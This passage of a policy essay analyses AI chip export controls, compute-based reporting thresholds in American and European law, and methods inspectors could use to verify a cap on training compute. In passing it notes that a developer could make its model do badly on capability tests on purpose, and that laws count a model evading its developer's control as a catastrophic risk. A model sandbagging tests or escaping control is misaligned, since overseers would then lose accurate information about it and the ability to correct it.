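The first argument against the controls is that they push China to replace American chips with its own. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026), a news site's article, reports that Chinese manufacturers supplied 41% of the country's market for AI servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55%. These figures need independent confirmation. The Chinese chips are worse than Nvidia's, but their sales fund new designs and lead more engineers to learn to write software for them. China was already spending heavily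 on its chip industry before 2022, so the controls are not the only cause of the shift, but they made domestic chips, already a government ambition, a necessity for private companies.

Substitution also destroys the leverage that Belfield's "NPT for AI" depends on. The United States could have used this leverage in January 2026, when Chinese companies badly wanted the H200. It asked for a fee and protection of American customers, but not for limits on training or a right to inspect.

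The controls may also make an agreement harder to reach. China denounced the bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government that believes its rival wants to keep it permanently behind will be suspicious of a proposal to cap training runs, as Moscow was of Baruch's plan. But a shortage of chips might instead make China more willing to agree, because a country that can't win a race has more to gain from stopping it. The Soviet Union rejected a freeze on missiles when it was behind, which supports the first prediction, but it was free to build more missiles, while China can't yet build enough good chips.

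The two sides predict different things for 2027, now that the United States has restricted chip rentals and Nvidia has stopped selling the H200. If a shortage of compute is holding Chinese developers back, their new models should fall further behind and the price of smuggled chips should rise. The lag would have to grow on private tests that no developer has seen, because distillation could hide it on public ones. Substitution will have worked if the lag stays at four months and Chinese companies train their best models on Huawei's chips.

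Researchers may be able to check which chips a developer used. The Indian Express reports that a study found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest they were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. The patterns can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad, and renting would have looked legal at the time. A similar test for Huawei's chips would be more useful for judging whether they are replacing Nvidia's, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights.

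## Legal thresholds on training compute and the effect of more efficient algorithms

Export controls restrict chip sellers in order to target foreign developers. The European Union, the United States and two American states have also written rules for developers that already have the chips. All of these rules set a reporting threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

### What crossing the number triggers

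| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and safety tests to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | In force |
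| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The American order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Companies had to report any planned or current training above the threshold, though no one needed permission to train a model (Federal Register, 2023). They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order also told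 the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models above the training threshold.

President Trump revoked that order and, in June 2026, signed a different one, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government now uses a classified test of hacking ability to choose which new models it wants to examine, and asks developers for 30 days to do so before they give other trusted partners access. Developers can decline, so a voluntary request based on a model's capability has replaced a federal requirement based on compute.

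The European threshold has more legal consequences than the American one did. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a smaller model on other grounds, such as its number of users. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order them to take a model off the European market, but that power covers the sale of a model, not its training.

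California passed SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He objected partly because SB 1047 looked only at the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might turn out to be as dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, records that the final version of that bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. An analysis for the California Assembly calls SB 53 "very light-touch". The law requires developers to publish information about how they handle catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the definition of such risk covers 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a model helping to make a weapon or evading its developer's control. The state's attorney general enforces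 the law through civil penalties, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small next to the cost of training a frontier model.

New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before the law took effect. The final version mostly follows California's law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

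None of these laws bans training a model, whatever its size. But they do show how well a FLOP threshold identifies dangerous models, which a training cap would also need to do.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who make the best case for these thresholds, accept that compute is a "very crude" measure of risk. More compute usually lowers a model's prediction error, a lower error usually means greater capability, and greater capability usually means more potential for harm. Each of these relationships is loose, and the last also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

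They still favour compute because a regulator needs some way to decide which models to examine, and the better measures come too late. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they know roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. A developer can cheat on a capability test by making its model do badly on purpose, but if it cuts compute while using the same algorithm, the model will actually be weaker.

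Training compute also correlates with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, assuming optimistic rental prices and excluding staff and experiments.

They conclude that a threshold should trigger reports, tests and perhaps temporary precautions such as better security. The test results should then determine what else the developer has to do. Other regulators already work this way. The European Union's law on online platforms, for example, requires any platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess its risks, because a large platform is worth checking even if it turns out to be harmless.

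Pistillo and colleagues reach the same view and call the threshold a filter and a trigger. Their agreement adds less support than it seems to, because Heim co-wrote both that paper and Sastry and colleagues' survey of compute governance. The argument for a reporting threshold is still strong. The case for a training cap is much weaker, because a cap would base the final decision on training compute, which Heim and Koessler want to use only for the initial decision.

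### The critics' case

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere, disputes two of the links between compute and risk. Better data, architectures and training methods raise capability without more compute. Risk also depends heavily on where people use a model. A program that searches historical archives and one that summarises hospital notes may be equally large, but a mistake in the second can kill someone. The paper compares compute thresholds to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage without considering whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire.

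Cohere's evidence on capability is weaker than it first appears because it compares models by parameter count rather than training compute. Cohere points out that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse on a public leaderboard than Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. But Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, and Meta trained the small Llama on about 15 trillion. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and Llama about 7 × 10^23. Llama therefore used about five times less compute, although it has 22 times fewer parameters. That is still a problem for a fixed threshold, but a smaller one than the parameter counts suggest.

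The primer makes better points about measurement. Some systems pass each question to one of several models, or pass one model's output to another, and the laws don't make clear whether developers should add up the compute for all the models. Developers may also try to stay just under the limit. Under the American order, a company could have avoided the 10^23 threshold for biology models by adding enough other data that biological sequences no longer made up most of the training data.

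Cohere wants regulators to look at models near the top of regularly updated benchmarks and to consider how people use them. It also complains that thresholds ignore present harms such as bias and misinformation, but this is a weak objection to the European law, which has separate rules for risky uses regardless of model size. Heim and Koessler agree that most AI rules shouldn't depend on compute.

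### How many models the thresholds cover

A compute threshold that works at first may later cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They started with the world's total AI compute, which they assumed would grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models, falling to 30% in 2027, and divided this share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. In those years, roughly 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

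| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When they applied the method to 2020–2023, the real counts all fell within the predicted ranges. This is reassuring, but it was not a very demanding test because they had fitted the model to data from those years. They also warn that their database leaves out obscure models, so the medians are probably too low.

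The forecast for 2026 is harder to check, because the leading developers seldom publish how much compute they use. Epoch AI had counted 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by April 2025, including six from the previous two months. Extrapolating from that rate of three a month gives about 90 by the end of 2026, which is within the forecast range. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A complete list would be a better test, though it would leave out models that nobody offers in Europe.

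The same growth has changed which models the American threshold covers. In mid-2024 Heim and Koessler described 10^26 operations as above the frontier, since no developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute. By April 2025 two public models had passed it. The threshold covered only hypothetical models when the White House chose it, but by the time California adopted it two years later, it covered existing ones.

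### How fast the compute for a given capability falls

The opposite problem is that dangerous models may slip under the threshold as algorithms improve. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / r^t after t years. The time for a tenfold fall is

t = 1 / log10(r)

Everything depends on r, and estimates of it differ enormously.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) analyzes more than 200 results, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. It fits an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data and its year, and uses the effect of the year, after allowing for the other two, to measure improvement in algorithms. It finds that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.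 Algorithms therefore became about 3 times as efficient each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate, based on benchmark scores instead of prediction error, is that algorithms become about 6 times more efficient each year, with a range of 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean no improvement, so the estimate is only slightly better than a guess.

The highest estimate comes from a researcher at MIRI, who looked at how quickly later developers match a score with less compute and put the improvement at between 16 and 60 times a year. This rate of catching up should be higher than the rate of progress at the frontier, because a developer that follows the leader can copy published methods, train on a stronger model's answers and choose data that suits the benchmarks. The estimate may also overstate gains in real ability if models have in effect been trained for the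 tests. But catching up is the right thing to measure for a regulator who wants to know when a smaller company or a criminal group could build something that only the leaders can build today.

The table applies each rate to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. A cluster of 32,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that much computation in 90 days.

| Improvement per year | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run |
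|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | About 1,200 |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP | About 150 |
| 16 times | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 8 |

If efficiency improved 60 times a year, a single H100 would be more than enough after three years. That is very hard to believe, which suggests that the highest rates describe a short burst of copying and can't continue for long. But even the lowest estimate, 3 times a year, is a problem for a fixed threshold. At that rate, matching a model that only just crosses the Californian line today would, in about two years, take less compute than the European line, which is ten times lower. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of computation per dollar every 2.1 years, so with efficiency improving 3 times a year, their $70 million training run would cost about $1 million after three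 years.

Comparing two models gives a rough check. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. DeepSeek's V3, released 21 months later, did better than the original GPT-4 on most tests. V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the two models are on opposite sides of the European threshold. Training compute fell sixfold in 21 months, or nearly threefold a year, and the true rate must be somewhat higher because V3 was the better model. A single pair of models is weak evidence for a general rate.

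### More capability after the main training run

Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call *pre-training*, and then improve it in various ways, which they call *post-training*. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They nevertheless wanted thresholds to count pre-training compute alone, partly because later training typically added only about 1% to the total. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was 14%.

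DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a small amount of additional training could greatly improve a model's mathematical ability. It used reinforcement learning to train its V3 model to reason at length before answering. The resulting model, R1, scored 80% on a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 39% for V3. DeepSeek reports that the additional training took 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.8 million for V3 itself, excluding failed experiments. About 5% more chip time therefore roughly doubled the score, and the total computing power used for training remained at roughly a third of the European threshold.

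Other developers soon used much more compute for reinforcement learning, the phase that follows pre-training. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI presented a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. If so, a count of pre-training alone would miss about half the total. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, which also suggests how important it has become.

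A model can do better without further training if its user devotes more compute to inference. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked problems, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Whenever the model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait", and the model often went back and corrected its mistakes. This raised its score on the same mathematics competition from 50% to 57%. The gain was modest and levelled off as they forced the model to reason for longer.

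Repetition can do much more if there's a cheap way to recognise success. If one attempt works with probability p, at least one of n independent attempts works with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent tries. This is worrying for hacking, because an attacker can tell at once whether a break-in has worked. Repeated tries help less in designing a pathogen, where someone has to test each attempt in a laboratory. Real attempts aren't independent, however, since a model that misunderstands a problem may fail in the same way every time.

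None of the four laws counts the compute used to run a finished model. Counting it would be hard because the developer can't know in advance how long every user will run the model on a task. Each new task requires more of this compute, which limits what someone with few chips can do.

Heim and Koessler expected that post-training would improve models only incrementally and would rarely let a model overtake one with far more pre-training. They may be right about the ranking, because the developers of larger models can use the same methods. But the ranking doesn't matter if a government is worried about a particular ability, such as hacking into power stations, because a model can have that ability without being the best.

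### Four ways to keep a threshold useful

Regulators could lower the threshold over time. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year, cutting the threshold to a third each year would keep it at the same level of capability. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. Heim and Koessler object to the hardware reason, since cheaper or faster chips let more people train a model with 10^25 FLOP but don't make that model any more dangerous.

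The problem with lowering the threshold is also that, as computing gets cheaper and algorithms need less of it, the rule soon covers start-ups and universities. Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at handling a given capability, in which case a regulator could lower the threshold more slowly, or even raise it.

The second approach ties the threshold to the frontier, for example at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that such a rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, with a 90% range of roughly 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that. But models behind the frontier also improve, and the rule would release them from oversight as the threshold rises. If the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, then after one year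 a model just below the threshold could be as capable as one that would have needed about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at the start, 12 times the original threshold.

| Rule | Threshold after three years | The same capability in today's FLOP | Number of models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^26 | Grows quickly |
| Lowered threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^25 | Grows fastest |
| A tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^28 | About 15 new ones a year |

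After three years, the frontier rule would not cover a model as capable as one that would take more than 10^28 FLOP to train today. Like Belfield's rising threshold, the rule makes sense only if the main danger comes from the newest systems. In the findings in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the California legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

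A third reply is to count all the compute. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Californian total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes after the original run. Under the preamble to the AI Act, developers should also count the compute for everything they do to improve a model before release, including generating artificial training data. Grok 4 shows why this is better than counting pre-training alone. Heim and Koessler's practical objection still applies, however, because thousands of other companies adapt each open-weight model, and someone would have to recalculate the total every time. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its developer only if the changes take more than a third of the original compute. A company that improved an open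 model as much as DeepSeek improved V3, using 5% more compute, would be far below that line.

R1 would also have fallen below a threshold that counted all compute. Covering it would require testing what the model can do, the fourth reply and the one most critics prefer. A capability test doesn't go out of date when algorithms improve, and it measures the effects of post-training as long as the testers use the best methods available. Trump's June 2026 order goes furthest in this direction because it covers models based on their hacking ability and has no compute threshold.

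Tests also have gaps. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American scheme will miss models if developers don't volunteer, if the government defines its category too narrowly or if 30 days is too short. A tester who fails to find an ability hasn't shown that the model lacks it. A test before release can't prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The most reasonable design is probably the one Heim and Koessler described in 2024, in which compute determines who must notify the regulator before training and test results determine what happens afterwards. R1 is a reason to also let the regulator call in small models that perform unusually well, as the Commission already can. With this change, the design would eventually catch most dangerous models, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building them.

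### Do better algorithms need large experiments?

Thresholds would go out of date less quickly if making algorithms more efficient required large amounts of compute, because rules that slowed the biggest training runs would then slow those improvements too.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. These improvements, together with others they found in the literature, explained less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, whereas Ho and colleagues' work implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with scale. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. It is only somewhat better than its predecessor in a small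 model but far better in a large one, so researchers who could run only small experiments might have underrated it. This also means that someone with few chips benefits less from better algorithms than the average rate suggests.

But a "large" training run in this sense may still fall well below the legal thresholds. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 fairly small models to learn how best to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. The curves they fitted to the results implied that most large models had too many parameters and too little data. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla did better on most tests. Its training run was much larger than the ones that produced the idea, but it took only about 6 × 10^23 FLOP,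 or 6% of the European threshold.

So a limit on the size of a single training run would do little to slow this kind of research. A limit on the total number of chips might do more. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and other work rather than for the final training runs of the models it released. Chinese developers' complaints about the chip shortage are consistent with this. But DeepSeek was short of chips when it developed several of the methods that made V3 cheap to train, and the shortage gave its engineers a strong reason to look for them.

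Developers can use a more efficient algorithm without the large number of chips that may have been needed to discover it. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could then build one without repeating their experiments. A restriction on compute can therefore slow efficiency gains only if it covers nearly everyone who might find them, or if the people who do find them keep them secret. Companies now publish less than in 2017, but employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and DeepSeek described its methods in detail.

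## How inspectors could check the use of AI chips

The laws with compute thresholds all rely on figures that developers report themselves. A training cap agreed between rival governments would need outside inspectors, because a government that secretly broke it might build a system that its rivals had agreed not to build.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out what inspectors would have to do. They would need to find the chips, confirm that declared chips are being used as their owners say, and establish that nobody has a large undeclared cluster. The paper proposes six layers of checks: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

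Baker and his co-authors think each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, so several together would catch violations that one missed. But a government that wants to cheat will target the verification task that is easiest to defeat. Perfect checks on declared data centres achieve little if it can hide another one. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

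### Finding the chips

Inspectors would start at the factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report for MIRI, estimates that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Each chip would get an identity number, and a central register would record every later sale and move. Owners would declare their data centres, and inspectors would visit them, pick numbers from the register at random and ask to see those chips. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would show whether any chips had left, much as American monitors watched the gate of the Soviet missile factory.

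None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that determined governments could set up the register and the counts in less than a year, and jointly monitored exits in less than two. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of them contain AI chips, and satellite pictures are unlikely to show which ones do.

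Chips already on the market are harder to find. Nobody has kept a central record of them, and the middle estimate is that 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024 alone. The register would therefore begin with gaps, which inspectors would have to fill from sales records, intelligence and whistleblowers.

Chips could also report their own location, as Nvidia's tracking tool already allows. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request was sent, the chip is within about 1,000 km of the sender. A delay can only make the chip look farther away. The weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted it could have another machine answer instead. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect their keys well enough against a government, and expect a suitable system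 to take two to four years.

### Checking what declared chips do

After counting the chips, inspectors would still have to find out what the chips are computing. The owner would log each job, and the inspectors would compare the log with evidence that the owner can't easily falsify.

Power meters are the simplest source of evidence. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, an open-weight model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. A meter can detect such a steady load, but a climate simulation may look similar, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The users in that test weren't trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method on users who were.

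Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors see the code briefly while they measure the chips. This would give the inspectors a reliable pattern for each approved job, and afterwards they would need only the measurements. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within two years.

Inspectors could also use sensors to estimate how much work the chips had done, then subtract the declared jobs to find any undeclared work. Baker and colleagues list three warning signs: a declared job runs more slowly than it should, the chips draw more power than the job needs, or the detailed pattern of measurements doesn't fit the job. The estimates will have errors, and in a large data centre even a small unexplained share of the work could be enough for a large training run.

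Inspectors could test the log itself by repeating part of the work. The owner would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data. Inspectors would choose one interval at random, rerun it on separate machines and check whether the result was approximately the same. If 1% of the records are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false record, but researchers have found that developers may be able to fake some results, so inspectors would need further tests. They would also need a data centre that both sides trust, since the owner won't send its model to a rival's laboratory. Scher and Thiergart think building one could take years of collaboration.

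*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. A device on each cable would turn the data into a *hash*, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Any change to the data gives a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the data from the hash. The inspectors would receive the hashes, while the owner would keep the data. Later the inspectors could pick a hash and require the owner to feed the matching data into a sealed facility, which would check it and release only an agreed answer.

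This design prevents an owner from rewriting the records. It detects a secret computation only through its results as they leave, so it depends on guards to make sure the results can't leave any other way. Cankaya and colleagues have published a specification and estimate that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

Inspectors could also restrict large training runs by slowing the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model, while a model answering questions sends out only a little text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if governments need something soon, because it uses existing technology and doesn't require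 access to code. However, it might stop the chips from producing images and video, which are much larger than text. It may also limit reinforcement learning less than other training, because much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers.

### Checks inside the chip

The chips could also keep the records themselves. *Secure boot* ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for each job stating which model, code and data the chip used. A related feature, *Confidential Computing*, lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

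Baker and colleagues think that such features could eventually give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip does, but current versions are probably easy for a government to defeat. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop helped break a certified security component made by Intel, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable products in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

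A chip could even block forbidden jobs, which would make a hidden cluster useless. But whoever controls the approvals could then switch off another country's AI industry, so Baker's team suggests requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses that power.

| Method | State of development in 2026 | Estimated time to readiness | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing records and basic power meters | In commercial use | Ready now | Ansari |
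| Chip register and physical counts | Ordinary technology, but no international register | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Comparing chip activity with approved jobs | Tested only on cooperative users | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Traffic recorders | Published design | A few months for a demonstration | Cankaya and colleagues |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Designs | 1–3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
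| Location signals that resist a government | Commercial version with weaker security | 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | Early versions in current chips | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |

These estimates assume that somebody funds the work. Scher and Thiergart made theirs in November 2024, and two years later several of the methods are still designs. Baker and colleagues report grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for secure processors that would sit beside AI chips, and another $2–10 million expected in 2025 for hardware checks generally. Ansari is more pessimistic about new chips that count their own operations, citing an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

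### How small a hidden cluster could be

The size of a hidden cluster depends on the limit it breaks. Suppose each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. Nvidia's B200 reaches this speed at about 44% of its peak. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip performs 8.64 × 10^21 operations. Dividing the total operations in a training run by this figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days.

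The table also shows how many chips inspectors would have to request at random for a 95% chance of discovering that some are missing. The calculation uses the same sampling formula as nuclear inspectors and assumes that the cheat has taken exactly as many chips as it needs from a register of 2 million.

| Size of the secret run (FLOP) | Chips needed | Power | Random checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
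| 10^26 | 11,600 | 16 megawatts | 520 |
| 10^25 | 1,160 | 1.6 megawatts | 5,200 |
| 10^24 | 116 | 0.16 megawatts | 51,000 |

A site that draws 16 megawatts needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling, which neighbours and electricity companies may notice and satellites may detect. But the smallest cluster in the table has only 15 servers, which would fit in one room, and draws about as much power as 130 American homes. A cheat can also use less equipment by taking longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over a whole year takes about 3,200 chips and 4.4 megawatts.

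Improving algorithms are a serious problem for a cap on training compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a cap of 10^26 FLOP must drop to 10^24 in about four years to block the same capability. By then, inspectors would be looking for a room rather than an industrial site. Baker and colleagues accept that inspections probably can't prevent violations of a fixed limit forever, but see inspections as a way to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences.

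Inspectors have several ways to look for hidden clusters. Infrared images can show waste heat, and suppliers of specialised cooling and power equipment know where they delivered it. Auditors can check whether a company's spending makes sense. During construction, inspectors can compare a declared data centre with its plans to check for concealed rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Baker's group treats these methods as supplements, because a capable government could probably get around any one of them.

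National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. Employees may know more, and many people work on a large model. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and Google credited 1,254 with contributing to its Gemini models. Under a whistleblower programme, staff could see some of what their employer had declared and would regularly meet inspectors in private, so an honest engineer could point out a false statement. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions.

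Whistleblower programmes are simple and could start early, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government as secretive as the one that ran Biopreparat. A small cluster needs few staff, and a government could choose them for their loyalty. AI may also take over much of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

### Training across scattered sites

Developers usually put the chips for a training run close together because the chips exchange data so often. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on roughly 100 H100 chips spread over three continents, with the sites combining results only once every 100 steps. Training on 1 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

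In March 2026 another group released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that was trained over the ordinary internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but only 5% of the European threshold. These projects show that scattered training works at a moderate scale, but not whether it works as well for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which would be about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's.

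Both runs used data-centre chips. Home computers are much less suitable, since a 70-billion-parameter model needs several times the memory of a gaming card, and home internet connections are slow. In late 2025 the start-up Pluralis opened a training run to owners of gaming cards, but the model had only 7.5 billion parameters. If each card performed 5 × 10^13 useful operations a second, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would require about 231,000 cards.

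Scattering a training run across many sites makes it much harder to detect from outside. If a government divided the 11,600 chips among 100 sites, each site would have 116 chips and draw 0.16 megawatts, like the smallest cluster in the table. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that scattered training will lose little efficiency and concludes that inspections would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. This would greatly increase the number of places to inspect.

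But the same 11,600 chips would still be missing from the register, and 520 random checks would probably still reveal the gap, which is a good reason to track chips rather than buildings. More sites also mean more staff who might talk. Training on home computers would be harder for inspectors to detect, because a register of AI chips wouldn't include gaming cards. Whistleblowers might then be the best source of evidence, since hundreds of thousands of cards would probably have many owners.

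### Are totals of FLOP enough?

Specialists disagree about how much inspectors need to know. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft for MIRI, Naci Cankaya argues that total FLOP and the split between training and inference are too coarse to catch a determined government. Governments might want to allow only approved models or forbid the use of models in fraud and weapons work. To check compliance, inspectors would need evidence that identifies every pass of data through a model.

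In principle, inspectors need only the total amount of computing used to check a cap alone, as Lamberth and Scharre argued. In practice, a total for a whole data centre doesn't show whether the chips trained one large model or many small ones, and an owner could describe one long run as several short ones. Inspectors would also need to know which jobs built on which earlier model, but they wouldn't need a record of every question a customer asks. Detailed records would also help if danger shifts from the main training phase to reinforcement learning or inference, as Scher and Thiergart expect.

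### Must both sides trust the same chips?

Scher and Thiergart want sampled jobs to be repeated on computing equipment that both governments trust. Such trust is hard to establish because any of the companies that design and make a chip might have hidden a flaw in it. Baker and colleagues suggest physically scanning a random sample of chips and comparing them with the published design, but nobody has yet shown that this works for the most advanced chips.

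Cankaya thinks governments can avoid the problem by having each side use its own simple processors and compare the results. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in an optical fibre, would give the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner would see if the inspectors' device sent out anything except the correct hashes. When the system needs random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

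This approach avoids the need to trust an opponent's chips, but both sides would have to trust the guards, cables and walls instead. Inspectors would continuously watch who enters the building and what they touch, and would install sensors to detect unexpected radio or sound signals. Cankaya assumes that such a system could be installed in existing data centres within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors. That is an ambitious target for a system nobody has built, and Cankaya invites engineers to find mistakes in the draft.

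### What the checks would expose

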